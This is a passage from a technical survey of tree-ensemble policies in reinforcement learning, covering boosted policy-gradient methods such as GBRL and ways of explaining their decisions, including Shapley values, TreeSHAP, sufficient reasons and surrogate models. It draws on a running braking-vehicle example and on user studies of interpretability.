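In practice the learner doesn't have both action values. It takes one action, records the total reward that follows, and multiplies this by the gradient of the logarithm of that action's probability. In the example, going produces a correction of +2.15 for brake and −2.15 for go, while braking produces +0.66 and −0.66. Weighted by how often each action is taken, these average 1.75 again, but the correction from any single attempt differs from that average. This noise is much larger with longer runs and random outcomes, so learning by trial and error needs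 many episodes. A leaf that covers many recorded states averages out some of the noise.

### The first ensembles

Kersting and Driessens (2008), in *Non-Parametric Policy Gradients*, derived this kind of update and used it with regression trees. They adjusted the policy directly instead of learning action values, partly because a small error in a value can change the chosen action and all the states that follow. Values can also be harder to represent than the policy, since they also encode how large the rewards are and how far away they are.

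Their main test was a simulated world of ten blocks, with about 55.7 million reachable states, in which the policy had to put one named block on top of another. The policy earned a reward only if it used the minimum number of moves, which random play achieves about 1.3% of the time. After roughly 2,000 episodes, the boosted policy had about 500 trees and solved 99% of the test cases in the minimum number of moves, outperforming three learners that estimated action values. The learning wasn't purely trial and error, because expert demonstrations made up 10% of the exploration in all the experiments. The trees tested logical conditions, such as whether a block has nothing on top of it, so their leaves don't correspond to boxes.

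A smaller experiment used a numerical state, the position of a robot in a corridor from 0 to 10. The robot could leave at either end for a reward of 20, and every other step gave a reward of −1. With 30 episodes for each new tree, the policy learned to go left in the left part and right in the right part. It was least certain in the middle, where the choice matters least.

Brown and Petrik (2018), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Methods*, had much less success on cart-pole. They used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, and added one tree after each batch of episodes. A neural network reached the maximum of 200 steps after around 400 episodes. The tree ensembles took 8,000 to 10,000 episodes to come close, and did not reach the maximum consistently.

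The ensembles also became unwieldy. To cap their size, Brown and Petrik tried recycling trees. Once the ensemble was full, they trained each new tree on both the latest episodes and an old tree's predictions, then discarded the old tree. Rewards fell soon after recycling began, at about episode 4,000, and never really recovered. This is probably because each new tree had to reproduce the old tree's predictions while also fitting a new correction. The old tree's splits suited the errors of an earlier policy, and the new correction needs different splits.

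The slow progress came from the learning process, since the trees themselves were capable of the task. When Brown and Petrik trained an ensemble to imitate an imperfect neural policy, it balanced the pole for all 200 steps in every episode. *Policy as Data* supports this reading. Both of its XGBoost variants reached the 500-step maximum on a longer version of cart-pole in all five runs. They also learned Acrobot, in which a two-part pendulum has to swing its tip above a line, with final scores of about −84 and −89.

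Those runs used a million steps each. Brown and Petrik used 10,000 episodes of at most 200 steps, or at most two million steps, so it is unclear whether those runs used less data. The gain in reliability is clearer. The ensembles can also stay fairly small. For cart-pole, the settings for the variant that trains on a store of recent data imply about 120 trees, each with a depth of at most 3.

### Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning

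*Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal, 2025) makes the broadest comparison between boosted trees and neural networks. Its system, GBRL, combines policy-gradient boosting with *actor-critic* methods, which are stronger learning algorithms than REINFORCE. These methods learn a policy (the actor) and an estimate of how much reward to expect from each state (the critic). The learner then judges an action by its advantage, which is how much the reward exceeds the critic's estimate, instead of by the raw total.

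The main comparison uses *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a common method for training neural policies. PPO performs several updates on the same batch of data but limits how far they can go. For each recorded action with advantage $A$, it maximises

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr),$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its probability when the data were collected, and "clip" keeps $\rho$ within the stated limits. With a typical $\epsilon$ of 0.2, a good action gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%. In the hand-computed update, the probability of braking rose from 0.27 to 0.34, or by 28%, so recorded instances of braking would have no further effect until the next batch. The formula doesn't depend on what produces the scores. A network passes the resulting gradient on to its weights, while GBRL fits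 the next tree to it.

The actor and critic in GBRL share their trees. In the braking example, each leaf would store one number for brake, one for go and one for the expected reward. The learner uses different step sizes for the policy entries and the value entry because they measure different things. Sharing saves memory and time, but every split then has to suit both the policy and the value estimate. The trained policy uses only the policy entries to choose an action.

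Fuhrer and colleagues also had to write new boosting software, because existing libraries are built for a fixed dataset with fixed labels. In reinforcement learning, both the states and the gradients change after every update, so GBRL alternates between building trees and interacting with the environment.

They trained trees and networks with PPO and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Five runs are enough to show large differences but not small ones, because results in reinforcement learning vary a lot from run to run. The outcome depended on the domain:

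| Domain | What the policy receives | Trees compared with networks |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, puzzles on a grid | types, colours and states of nearby objects | better |
| Football, a simulated match | positions and other facts about the players and the ball | better on most tasks |
| Classic control, such as cart-pole | a few positions and speeds | about equal |
| Atari RAM, video games | the 128 bytes of the console's memory | worse on most games |

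Fuhrer and colleagues also tested trees on equation solving, noisy inputs, irrelevant inputs and football matches with players missing. They conclude that trees handle irregular relationships between states and actions better than neural networks do, and are more robust to inputs unlike those seen in training. They also tested misleading correlations, which are relevant to explaining a decision.

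### Why the type of input matters

Each test in a tree uses a single variable, which suits the objects in MiniGrid. If a variable indicates whether the object ahead is a door, a key or a wall, one or two tests can isolate the relevant case, and the new leaf value affects no other case. A network multiplies the same variable, encoded as one or more numbers, by weights that it also uses for other cases.

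Solving equations has a similar irregularity. The next step in solving $3x+1=7$ is to subtract 1, but in solving $3x+0=6$ it is to divide by 3. Changing the constant from 1 to 0 changes the correct action, while many other small changes to the numbers do not. A tree can place a threshold exactly where the action changes. Networks tend to learn smooth functions, and they need more training to produce such a jump.

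Testing one variable at a time also helps trees ignore irrelevant inputs. For each test, the learning algorithm picks the variable that best separates the gradients, and variables it never picks don't affect the tree's output. In a network, every input has some influence from the start, so training has to reduce the influence of the irrelevant ones. But with little data and hundreds of irrelevant variables, a tree will sometimes use one because it happens to separate the gradients best by chance.

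The ensemble's scores are bounded, which matters when inputs are noisy or unfamiliar. No input can raise a score above the sum of each tree's largest leaf value. In the braking example, a faulty sensor that reports a distance of 1,000 gives the same scores as a distance of 6. In a typical network, the scores continue along a straight line outside the range of the training data, so one extreme reading can outweigh all the others. Bounded scores can still be wrong, though. If the vehicle's speed is 1 and the true distance is 3, the reading of 1,000 makes it go when it should brake. A small error near a threshold can also cause the wrong action, since at that speed the vehicle brakes at $d=3.9$ and goes at $d=4.1$.

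Trees are at a disadvantage when the useful information lies in a combination of inputs. Suppose a paddle should move up whenever the ball is higher than the paddle, and both heights are whole numbers from 0 to 15. One unit of a neural network can compute the difference with two weights. A tree ensemble can represent the same difference, but it needs 15 one-test trees that each add 1 when the ball's height passes a different threshold, and 15 more that subtract 1 in the same way for the paddle. The data must contain evidence for each of the 30 thresholds. Atari memory contains many such raw quantities, which probably explains much of the trees' poor results there, although the comparison does not isolate this cause.

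No sum of shallow trees can represent certain combinations of conditions. Suppose the right action depends on whether an even number of $n$ switches is on. If no path in any tree tests all $n$ switches, every leaf leaves at least one untested. Half of the states in that leaf then have an even count and half an odd count, so the leaf margin favours the right action in half of them and the wrong action, by the same amount, in the other half. Over all possible states, the margins for the right action therefore add up to zero. If the policy were right in every state, that total would be positive, so no such sum can be right everywhere. A small network can represent the rule, though it is also hard to train a network to learn it.

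A tree could control the paddle with a single test if someone supplied the difference between the two heights as a variable. Purpose-built variables helped Farooq and Iqbal's drone policies in a similar way. How trees compare with networks therefore depends partly on how much work people have put into describing the state.

### Evidence from 2026

*Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (Milec, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees with neural networks in nine games. The agents learn through self-play, without policy gradients. In the board-game versions, an agent plays 10,000 games while storing its latest value estimates in a table. It then trains a new ensemble on the table, empties the table and repeats, so the ensemble doesn't grow from round to round. This resembles fitted Q iteration with new data in each round.

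In tic-tac-toe, Connect-4, Othello and Hex, the tree agents improved much faster at first than a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural method for learning action values. In Hex, one tree agent levelled off after about 125,000 games while the DQN kept improving. Milec and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of the table and the need to look further ahead. Another possible reason is that winning at Hex depends on a combination of many inputs, because the pieces must form a chain across the whole board.

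The remaining five games involve hidden information, as poker does. The baseline for these games was Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization (DeepCFR), which learns how much better each action would have done than the policy's own play. DeepCFR retrains its network from scratch in every round, so the network's ability to learn gradually gives it no advantage. Replacing the network with boosted trees made the policies less exploitable by a perfect opponent in all four smaller games. In the largest game, a simplified form of Texas Hold'em, the trees won about a tenth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand against a single-network version of DeepCFR.

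In that game, the trees took about 15 times as long to train as the networks on the same amount of data, and about 1.5 times as long with a quarter of the data and smaller ensembles. Milec and colleagues also tried smaller and larger networks, and both did worse than the original, so a badly chosen network size doesn't explain the result. But DQN and DeepCFR are basic methods by now, and the experiments don't show how trees would do against the strongest game-playing programs. The poker policies have to randomise because an opponent could exploit a fixed choice, so the usual argmax would not suit these games.

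Another approach uses a neural network only during training. *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Yang et al., 2026) combines a neural critic with an actor made of rules. The method matched or exceeded representative alternatives in seven environments. A policy doesn't need its critic to act, so a neural critic doesn't make the finished controller harder to analyse. This is a reason not to share trees between actor and critic when readability matters more than speed.

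Boosting may not be necessary. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis, presents a way to train a single decision tree, including its tests, by gradient descent, and uses it with PPO and a related actor-critic method. The resulting tree is compact, and each test uses one variable. Unlike imitation, this method optimises the tree's own reward, so no performance is lost in copying a neural teacher. However, a single tree lacks the flexibility of a sum of trees.

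The original case for trees in reinforcement learning has also weakened. Fuhrer and colleagues built on the long-standing success of boosted trees on tabular data, where they usually beat networks. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a network that trains on artificial tables and then makes predictions for a new table without updating its weights. On datasets with up to a million rows and 200 variables, it outperforms boosted trees tuned for eight hours. *TabQL* (2026) applies models of this kind to control. It gives a fixed, pretrained model a set of recorded transitions, a state and an action, and uses the model's output as the action value. Each new transition added to the set affects the next prediction.

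Given these models, we can no longer safely assume that trees are generally better for structured inputs. The GBRL results still stand, but they concern networks trained from scratch on each task. The structure of the finished policy may be the more lasting reason to choose trees, because a pretrained network has no leaves or boxes with constant scores.

### Growth and continuous actions

Policy-gradient boosting adds a tree with every update and removes none. If each batch of 2,048 steps leads to ten updates, a million-step run produces nearly 4,900 trees. Choosing an action requires finding one leaf in every tree, and many early trees mainly reflect a bad policy that later trees had to cancel. Retraining an ensemble from scratch, as Milec and colleagues do, keeps the size fixed but takes more time per round.

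An ensemble can also be compressed after training. In *Compressing tree ensembles through Level-wise Optimization and Pruning*, Devos, Martens and colleagues (2025) do this by pruning trees or removing them entirely. They point out that the time needed to verify an ensemble often grows exponentially with its size, so a smaller policy can be worth some loss of reward. Brown and Petrik's recycling tried to solve the harder problem of saving space while the policy was still changing.

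Some popular training methods for continuous actions, such as a steering angle or a braking force, also don't work with a tree critic. In these methods, the critic takes the action as an input, and the learner uses the slope of the critic's output to tell whether slightly more force would be better. A tree ensemble's output is constant within each box, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist at the thresholds. A tree critic can still rank two particular forces, but its slope doesn't show whether to increase or decrease a force.

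PPO doesn't need this slope. For a continuous action, the ensemble's output can be the mean $\mu(s)$ of a bell-shaped distribution with spread $\sigma$, from which the policy draws its action during training. The gradient with respect to the mean is

$$\frac{a-\mu(s)}{\sigma^2}\,A.$$

If the mean force is 0.2, the spread is 0.5 and a force of 0.5 has an advantage of 2, the gradient for the mean is (0.3 / 0.25) × 2 = 2.4. A step size of 0.05 then moves the mean from 0.2 to 0.32. The learner fits a tree to these gradients, as it does for scores. Fuhrer and colleagues report that GBRL is competitive with neural networks on standard continuous-control tasks.

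After training, such a policy typically uses the mean itself as its action, so margins and policy regions as defined here don't apply. A designer can restore the argmax by restricting the action to a fixed set of values, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five levels for each of six joints give 15,625 actions, each with its own entry in every leaf.

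## Why did the policy choose this action in this state?

We can answer part of this question exactly by listing the leaf values that the policy added up. This list has one entry per tree, but people usually want an explanation in terms of state variables, such as distance or speed. To give one, we have to choose what to compare the state with, and the explanation depends on that choice.

### One term per tree

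Someone who asks why the vehicle braked usually wants to know why it braked instead of going on. We can answer this with the margin of brake over go. At $d=5$ and $v=3.5$, Trees 1, 2 and 3 contributed −2, +2 and +2 to this margin. Tree 1 therefore counts against braking, and removing either Tree 2 or Tree 3 would make the two actions tie.

With more than two actions, the chosen action has a separate margin over each alternative action, and each margin has its own list of contributing trees. A robot may have turned left rather than right because of one group of trees, and turned left rather than moved forward because of another.

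The lists can be long, since a policy trained by boosting may have thousands of trees. How the total is divided among the trees is also partly arbitrary. If we add 1 to the brake entry in both leaves of Tree 1 and subtract 1 from the brake entry in both leaves of Tree 2, the terms become −1, +1 and +2, but the policy doesn't change.

A more basic problem is that each term in the sum belongs to a tree, not to a *feature* (the usual name in this literature for a state variable). Tree 3 contributes +2 only because the distance is below 6 *and* the speed is at least 3, so the +2 belongs to neither feature alone. The speed also affects Tree 2. We could print the path through every tree, but *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes this as unhelpful for ensembles of many trees. An explanation with one term per feature needs a rule for dividing credit among features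 that act together.

### Shapley values

The usual rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the margin. We pick a *reference* state and change its features to their current values one at a time, noting how much the margin changes at each step. The result depends on the order, so we average over all orders. If $m(S)$ is the margin when the features in the set $S$ have their current values and the others have their reference values, the *Shapley value* of feature $i$ is

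$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\bigl(m(P\cup\{i\})-m(P)\bigr),$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $P$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order.

Suppose we want to know why the vehicle brakes at $d=5$ and $v=3.5$, when it goes at $d=7$ and $v=1$. The calculation needs four margins:

| Distance | Speed | Margin of brake over go |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (reference) | 1 (reference) | −4 |
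| 5 | 1 (reference) | −4 |
| 7 (reference) | 3.5 | −1 |
| 5 | 3.5 | +2 |

Changing the distance first adds 0, and changing the speed then adds 6. Changing the speed first adds 3, and changing the distance then adds 3. The averages are 1.5 for distance and 4.5 for speed, which sum to the full rise of 6 from −4 to +2.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) lists four conditions and states that only Shapley values meet all four. The features' values add up to the total change. When two functions are added, each feature's value for the sum is the sum of its values for the two functions. Features that always have the same effect get equal values, and a feature that never has an effect gets zero.

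The conditions don't determine which quantity to explain. Suppose we explain the choice, coded as 1 for braking and 0 for going, instead of the margin. The vehicle brakes only in the last of the table's four states, so whichever feature changes second gets all the credit, and each feature's average over the two orders is 0.5. Speed gets three times as much credit as distance for the margin, but the two get equal credit for the choice. Both results are correct, because the margin depends on how far apart the scores are, while the choice depends only on which score is higher.

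### How TreeSHAP computes the values

The formula needs a margin for every subset of the features. Two features have 4 subsets, 20 have about a million, and the 128 bytes of Atari memory have more than $10^{38}$. Lundberg and colleagues' *TreeSHAP* algorithm computes the exact result without enumerating every subset.

A feature's value for the whole ensemble is the sum of its values for the individual trees, so the algorithm can first treat each tree separately. Between the reference and the current state, Tree 1's output doesn't change, Tree 2 contributes 3 to speed, and Tree 3 contributes 1.5 to each feature. The totals are again 4.5 for speed and 1.5 for the other feature.

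Within a tree, the algorithm uses the fact that each leaf depends only on the features tested on its path. With a single reference, we can work out a leaf's contribution from its box. Let $A$ be the features for which only the current value lies within the box's limits, and $B$ those for which only the reference value does. If some feature fits with neither value, no mixture of the two states reaches the leaf. Otherwise, a mixture reaches it exactly when it takes all of $A$ from the current state and all of $B$ from the reference. Counting the orders in which one feature completes or breaks this combination shows that a leaf with margin $\nu$ gives

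$$+\nu\,\frac{(|A|-1)!\,|B|!}{(|A|+|B|)!}\ \text{ to each feature in } A,\qquad -\nu\,\frac{|A|!\,(|B|-1)!}{(|A|+|B|)!}\ \text{ to each feature in } B.$$

For Tree 3 the contributions are:

| Leaf | Leaf margin | Only current value fits | Only reference value fits | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ of 6 or more | −1 | none | distance | +1 | 0 |
| $d$ below 6, $v$ below 3 | −1 | distance | speed | −0.5 | +0.5 |
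| $d$ below 6, $v$ of 3 or more | +2 | distance, speed | none | +1 | +1 |

The columns add up to 1.5 each. One pass over the leaves has replaced the sum over subsets.

The main version of TreeSHAP handles unknown features without a reference state. When a tree tests a feature treated as unknown, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the number of training examples that took it. It also tracks the share of feature subsets of each size that reach each leaf, because a subset's weight in the Shapley formula depends on its size. The running time grows in proportion to $TLD^2$ for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each and a depth of at most $D$. For 1,000 trees with 16 leaves each and a depth of 4, this product is 256,000, regardless of how many features the state has.

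A neural network has no leaves to go through in this way, so a general method has to run it on many mixtures of values. With few inputs this is easy. A network that controlled the braking vehicle would need only four runs, and TreeSHAP would have no real advantage. With many inputs the exact sum takes too much computation, so *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) approximates both the sum and the margins in it. Even sampling can be slow. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that using it to explain predictions on a medical dataset with 333 features, with little noise, would have taken almost two days of processor time. They ran this test on boosted trees, but people use the same sampling methods for networks.

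Better algorithms probably won't remove the difference entirely. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that even the single-reference values are intractable for some types of network, under standard assumptions about computation. For sums of trees, they can be computed in polynomial time. But the same paper proves that explaining the class a tree ensemble outputs, instead of its sum, is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a polynomial-time method. For a policy, the 1.5 and 4.5 for the margin are therefore quick to compute even in a large ensemble, while the 0.5 and 0.5 for the choice may not be.

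### The reference changes the answer

Here are the Shapley values for the same decision, braking at $d=5$ and $v=3.5$, with four different references:

| Reference | Margin there | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d=7$, $v=1$ | −4 | +1.5 | +4.5 |
| $d=5$, $v=2.5$ | −1 | 0 | +3 |
| $d=7$, $v=3.5$ | −1 | +3 | 0 |
| $d=3$, $v=1$ | +1 | −5 | +6 |

The decision is due entirely to speed in the second row and entirely to distance in the third. In the last row distance counts against braking, because 5 is further from the obstacle than 3. The rows are consistent because each answers a different question. The second row, for example, explains why the vehicle brakes, given that at the same distance and a lower speed it would have gone. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the comparison to fit the question. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that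 data of this kind rarely have a neutral default for the comparison, and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attribution.

Many tools average over a collection of states, called the *background*, instead of using one reference. Suppose half the background states are at $d=7$ and $v=1$ and half at $d=5$ and $v=3.5$. To get *interventional* Shapley values, we compute the result for each reference and average them, which gives 0.75 for distance and 2.25 for speed. This calculation uses mixtures such as $d=5$ and $v=1$, which never occur in the background. *Conditional* Shapley values avoid such mixtures by averaging only over background states that match the known features. Here, either feature identifies which of the two states we are in, so each gets 1.5.

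Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version because a policy's behaviour in impossible states is hard to interpret. But this version can credit a feature that the policy never uses. If the vehicle had a second speedometer that no tree tests, its reading would get credit because it reveals the speed. The interventional version therefore seems safer for finding out which inputs a controller relies on. It is also much easier to compute, since Marzouk and colleagues list the conditional version as NP-hard even for a single decision tree when the background is a dataset.

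TreeSHAP's training-count weighting only approximates the conditional version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that TreeSHAP's results differ from the interventional ones whenever features are correlated, and they can depend on the order of the tests. Take Tree 3 and assume that the two background states were also the training data. If we know only that $d=5$, the path leads to the branch below 6, where every training example had a speed of 3.5, so the expected margin is 2. If we know only that $v=3.5$, the first test is on the unknown distance, so the expected margin stays at 0.5, the same as with nothing known. Distance therefore gets all 1.5 of the credit. A tree that tested speed first could give the same output in every state, but speed would then get all the credit. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) warns that such choices affect the quality of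 attributions as well as their size, so a bar chart of Shapley values means little unless we know which version produced it.

### Sufficient reasons

Another kind of explanation, a *sufficient reason*, needs no reference. It is a set of feature values that fixes the choice whatever the other features are, and from which we can't drop any value without losing this guarantee. At $d=3$ and $v=1$, the distance alone is a sufficient reason for braking, because at $d=3$ Tree 1 contributes +3 and the other two trees contribute at least −1 each, so the margin is at least +1 at any speed. At $d=5$ and $v=3.5$, both values are needed, because the vehicle goes if we change only the speed to 1 or only the distance to 7.

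Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, illustrate the idea with Susan, a patient whom a decision tree classifies as susceptible to a disease. She is over 55, has blood type A and is overweight. Her age and blood type together are one sufficient reason for the decision, and her age and weight are another. They also define *necessary reasons*, minimal properties of the case that we would have to violate to change the decision. For Susan, one is her age. The other is "overweight or blood type A", so changing only her weight or only her blood type would not change the decision. Changing both works for some new values, such as normal weight and type O, but not for others, such as underweight and type AB.

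A more general form of sufficient reason replaces the exact values with ranges. For the vehicle at $d=5$ and $v=3.5$, the reason becomes "distance below 6 and speed of at least 3". This is more useful because it covers other states in which the vehicle brakes for the same reason. Ji and Darwiche work with forests that decide by majority vote, but their definitions depend only on which decision the model makes, so they also apply to ensembles that sum scores.

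Shapley values and sufficient reasons guarantee different things. Consider braking at $d=3$ and $v=3.5$, again with $d=7$ and $v=1$ as the reference. The margin rises from −4 to +7, of which distance gets 6.5 and speed gets 4.5. Speed also got 4.5 at $d=5$, but there a lower speed would have made the vehicle go, whereas at $d=3$ the speed makes no difference to the choice. The Shapley value is the same in both cases because it measures speed's contribution to the margin, which can be large even when the choice does not depend on speed. Sufficient reasons distinguish the two cases, because distance alone is sufficient for braking at $d=3$ but not at $d=5$.

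On the other hand, a sufficient reason doesn't show how close the decision was or rank the features it contains. Its guarantee also covers every combination of values, including ones that never occur, so it may have to include features that make no difference in practice. Finding one also takes much more computation. TreeSHAP runs in polynomial time, whereas *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) shows that finding a smallest sufficient reason for a random forest is, as far as anyone knows, harder than an NP-complete problem. A sufficient reason is still the better choice for a user who needs to rely on the explanation, for example to decide whether a faulty speedometer could have caused the braking.

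### A test with a misleading box

Fuhrer and colleagues used Shapley values to study whether policies rely on misleading correlations. In their task, an agent in a grid world observes an instruction to pick up a red, green or blue ball. The balls are in random places. The room may also contain a red box, which is irrelevant to the task and stands next to either the target ball or another ball. A policy that has learned to look for the box instead of the ball will do worse when the box is next to another ball or absent.

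Again using five seeds, they measured the reward both in arrangements like those in training and in different ones. The trees earned more than the networks in every arrangement, but the rewards appear only as plots, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. Because the trees also led in the familiar arrangements, part of their lead in the unfamiliar ones may come from having learned the task better. The drop in reward from familiar to unfamiliar arrangements would measure reliance on the box better than the reward itself.

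To see what the policies relied on, Fuhrer and colleagues mapped the Shapley values of the score for picking up the ball at the final action of a successful run. The red box stood next to the red target ball. For the trees, the target ball had the largest positive value and the instruction the second largest, while the other balls had negative values and the box had almost no influence. For the network, the cells around the target mattered most, and the instruction and the box had negative values. They conclude that the network relies on spurious correlations and lacks a goal-oriented strategy.

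The maps fit this conclusion but are weak evidence for it. They cover one action in one run, in which both policies succeeded. They explain the score for picking up the ball, not its margin over the other actions' scores. A feature that lowers this score may lower the others even more, in which case it favours picking up the ball despite its negative value. The policies' inputs also differed, since the trees received each grid cell as a single category while the network received it as several numbers. As with the vehicle, a different background could change the signs of the values.

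The rewards are better evidence about the box than the maps are, because the experimenters moved the box when measuring rewards. A more convincing use of the maps would be to move only the box in many states from all five seeds and check whether the margin changes as the Shapley values suggest.

### Explaining a neural policy through a surrogate

For a neural policy, another option is to train a simpler student to imitate it and then explain the student, here called a *surrogate*. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, do this for two Atari games and for LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land softly. Their method has several stages:

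1. Run the trained policy for 1,000 episodes and record its states and actions.
2. For the Atari games, use a neural network to compress the images into 16 numbers.
3. Compute Shapley values for these numbers, or for the eight physical variables in LunarLander.
4. Train a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to predict the policy's actions.
5. Measure each surrogate's fidelity, and the reward it earns when it acts on its own.

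The first difficulty is that the 16 numbers have no known meaning. In one Ms. Pac-Man state, the surrogate tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. This describes the tree's decision exactly, but a person can't relate it to ghosts or walls. Qian and colleagues also had a language model put the explanation into words, but it mostly restated the thresholds. This problem doesn't arise in LunarLander, where a test on vertical speed is easy to understand.

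The surrogate is also a different policy from the network it imitates. In LunarLander, the tree that imitated a deep Q-network agreed with it in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its reward. Logistic regression agreed in only 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of the reward. In the 22% of states where the tree disagrees, its path explains an action that the network did not take. The trees did much better in the Atari games, where they earned nearly as much reward as the networks or slightly more. But two of the six Atari policies took the same action in every state, so matching them was trivial. The published diagrams also show trees cut down to a depth of three, whereas the reported results come from the full trees.

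A tree-ensemble policy needs no surrogate, because we explain the same trees that choose the actions. This holds even if the trees were trained to imitate a neural network, as long as the trees, not the network, control the system. But if the ensemble received the same 16 numbers as inputs, its explanations would be exact but just as hard to understand.

### One choice and its consequences

We can use tree terms, Shapley values and a sufficient reason, all exact, to explain why the vehicle goes at $d=5$ and $v=2.5$. But we can't tell from them that going in this state leads to a collision, because that depends on how the vehicle moves and what it does next, which aren't part of the sum of leaf values.

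Beechey and colleagues therefore distinguish between explaining behaviour and explaining outcomes. In their example, a car follows road signs through two junctions. At the first, the sign makes the car turn right, but a left turn would reach the destination by an equally long route, so the sign gets credit for the turn but none for the reward. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. A car that follows the sign earns 9 from there, and one that has to guess earns 4 on average, so the sign gets credit for 5 points of reward.

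*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows that when scores are learned as action values, dividing a score among the features explains only the prediction of future reward, which may be wrong. After one round of fitted Q iteration, the predicted value of going at $d=5$ and $v=2.5$ was 1, and we could have divided that 1 exactly between distance and speed whether or not it was correct. To explain the outcome, we have to change the information the policy receives in one state and follow what happens afterwards, which requires a simulator or a model of the environment as well as the trees.

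## Can a person understand a policy made of many trees?

Researchers disagree about whether tree ensembles are interpretable. In *PINE*, Yajima and Matsui (2026) call them interpretable and give this as a reason for their use in medicine and finance. Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, considered it a Herculean task to delve into the "tangled web" behind a vote of 100 trees, as quoted in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025). In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) exclude policies made of hundreds of trees from their study because such policies "lack interpretability".

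Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for three different things:

- A person can work out a single decision by hand.
- A person can grasp the whole policy, well enough to say what it will do in situations they have not checked.
- A program can quickly answer questions about the policy, such as which variables are enough to fix a decision.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) separates following a decision from reading the whole policy, a distinction taken from Zachary Lipton. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies what a program can compute.

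To work out one decision of an ensemble of 20 trees, each with 16 leaves and a depth of 4, a person has to do 80 tests and then add 20 numbers for each action. This is tedious but not difficult. The whole policy has 300 tests and 320 leaves, which would fit on a few pages. But someone who has read all of it still doesn't know what the policy does, because the action depends on the combination of leaves, and there are $16^{20}$ combinations, or about $1.2\times10^{24}$.

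The number of leaf combinations that can occur depends mostly on how many variables the trees share. Suppose the 300 tests use only two variables, with 150 thresholds each. The thresholds cut the state space into 151 × 151 = 22,801 cells, and all the states in a cell reach the same leaves, so at most 22,801 combinations can occur. Spreading the 300 thresholds evenly over eight variables raises the limit to about 4.8 trillion. If every tree tests four yes/no variables of its own, no leaf in one tree rules out a leaf in another, and all $16^{20}$ combinations occur.

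These counts can overstate the difficulty, since many configurations may lead to the same action. The braking example has eight output configurations, but its policy can be stated in one sentence.

### What user studies have tested

Nearly all the evidence on how well people understand tree policies concerns single trees. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people worked out what a tree, a list of if-then rules and a neural network would do in five states of the cart-pole task. They were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable. The researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic easier. When participants later saw the full network, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

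*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) reports a similar test in which 34 people computed the outputs of driving policies. They were faster and more accurate with the tree than with the network, and did about as well when the tree was written out as text. Practice didn't improve their accuracy, which was highest on the first of three attempts.

However, people's ratings don't always match their performance. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted the actions of a self-driving car. Overall, they predicted better with a tree than with a text explanation, but they rated a reworded version of the text as more useful. People with little computing experience predicted better with the reworded text than with the tree, so how easy a tree is to follow depends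 partly on the reader.

Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to infer actions from one tree for Ms. Pac-Man, and they report the results only as charts. The four published questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree starts with a test on feature 13. The questions therefore seem to belong to a different tree, so the study provides little evidence of how readable the published one is.

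Two studies come closer to ensembles, though neither involves a policy. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) extracted a tree with 31 nodes from a random forest that predicts diabetes risk, and 91% of users answered a question about the tree correctly. But the users never saw the forest, so the result doesn't show that they understood it. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) describes two experts thinking aloud while they used a tool for exploring a forest that classifies samples of glass. That is too few people to measure understanding, though enough to find faults in a tool.

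None of these studies asked people to predict what a sum of trees would do. A single tree's advantage over a network probably comes partly from needing just a few comparisons and little or no arithmetic. An ensemble of 20 trees would lose much of that advantage.

Because user studies are expensive, Kohler and colleagues measure the policies themselves. They rewrite each policy as a plain program that performs one operation at a time. They use the program's running time to estimate the effort of following a decision, and its size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading the policy. Across about 40,000 linear formulas, trees and small networks, they found that no type of policy had the best trade-off between reward and interpretability in every task. They did not include tree ensembles, but by these measures an ensemble of 20 similar trees would be roughly 20 times as hard to follow and to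 read as one of its trees.

### What a program can compute

A program has no trouble with the arithmetic, but it does have trouble with questions that cover many states. Bassan and colleagues compare five such questions for a single tree and for an ensemble:

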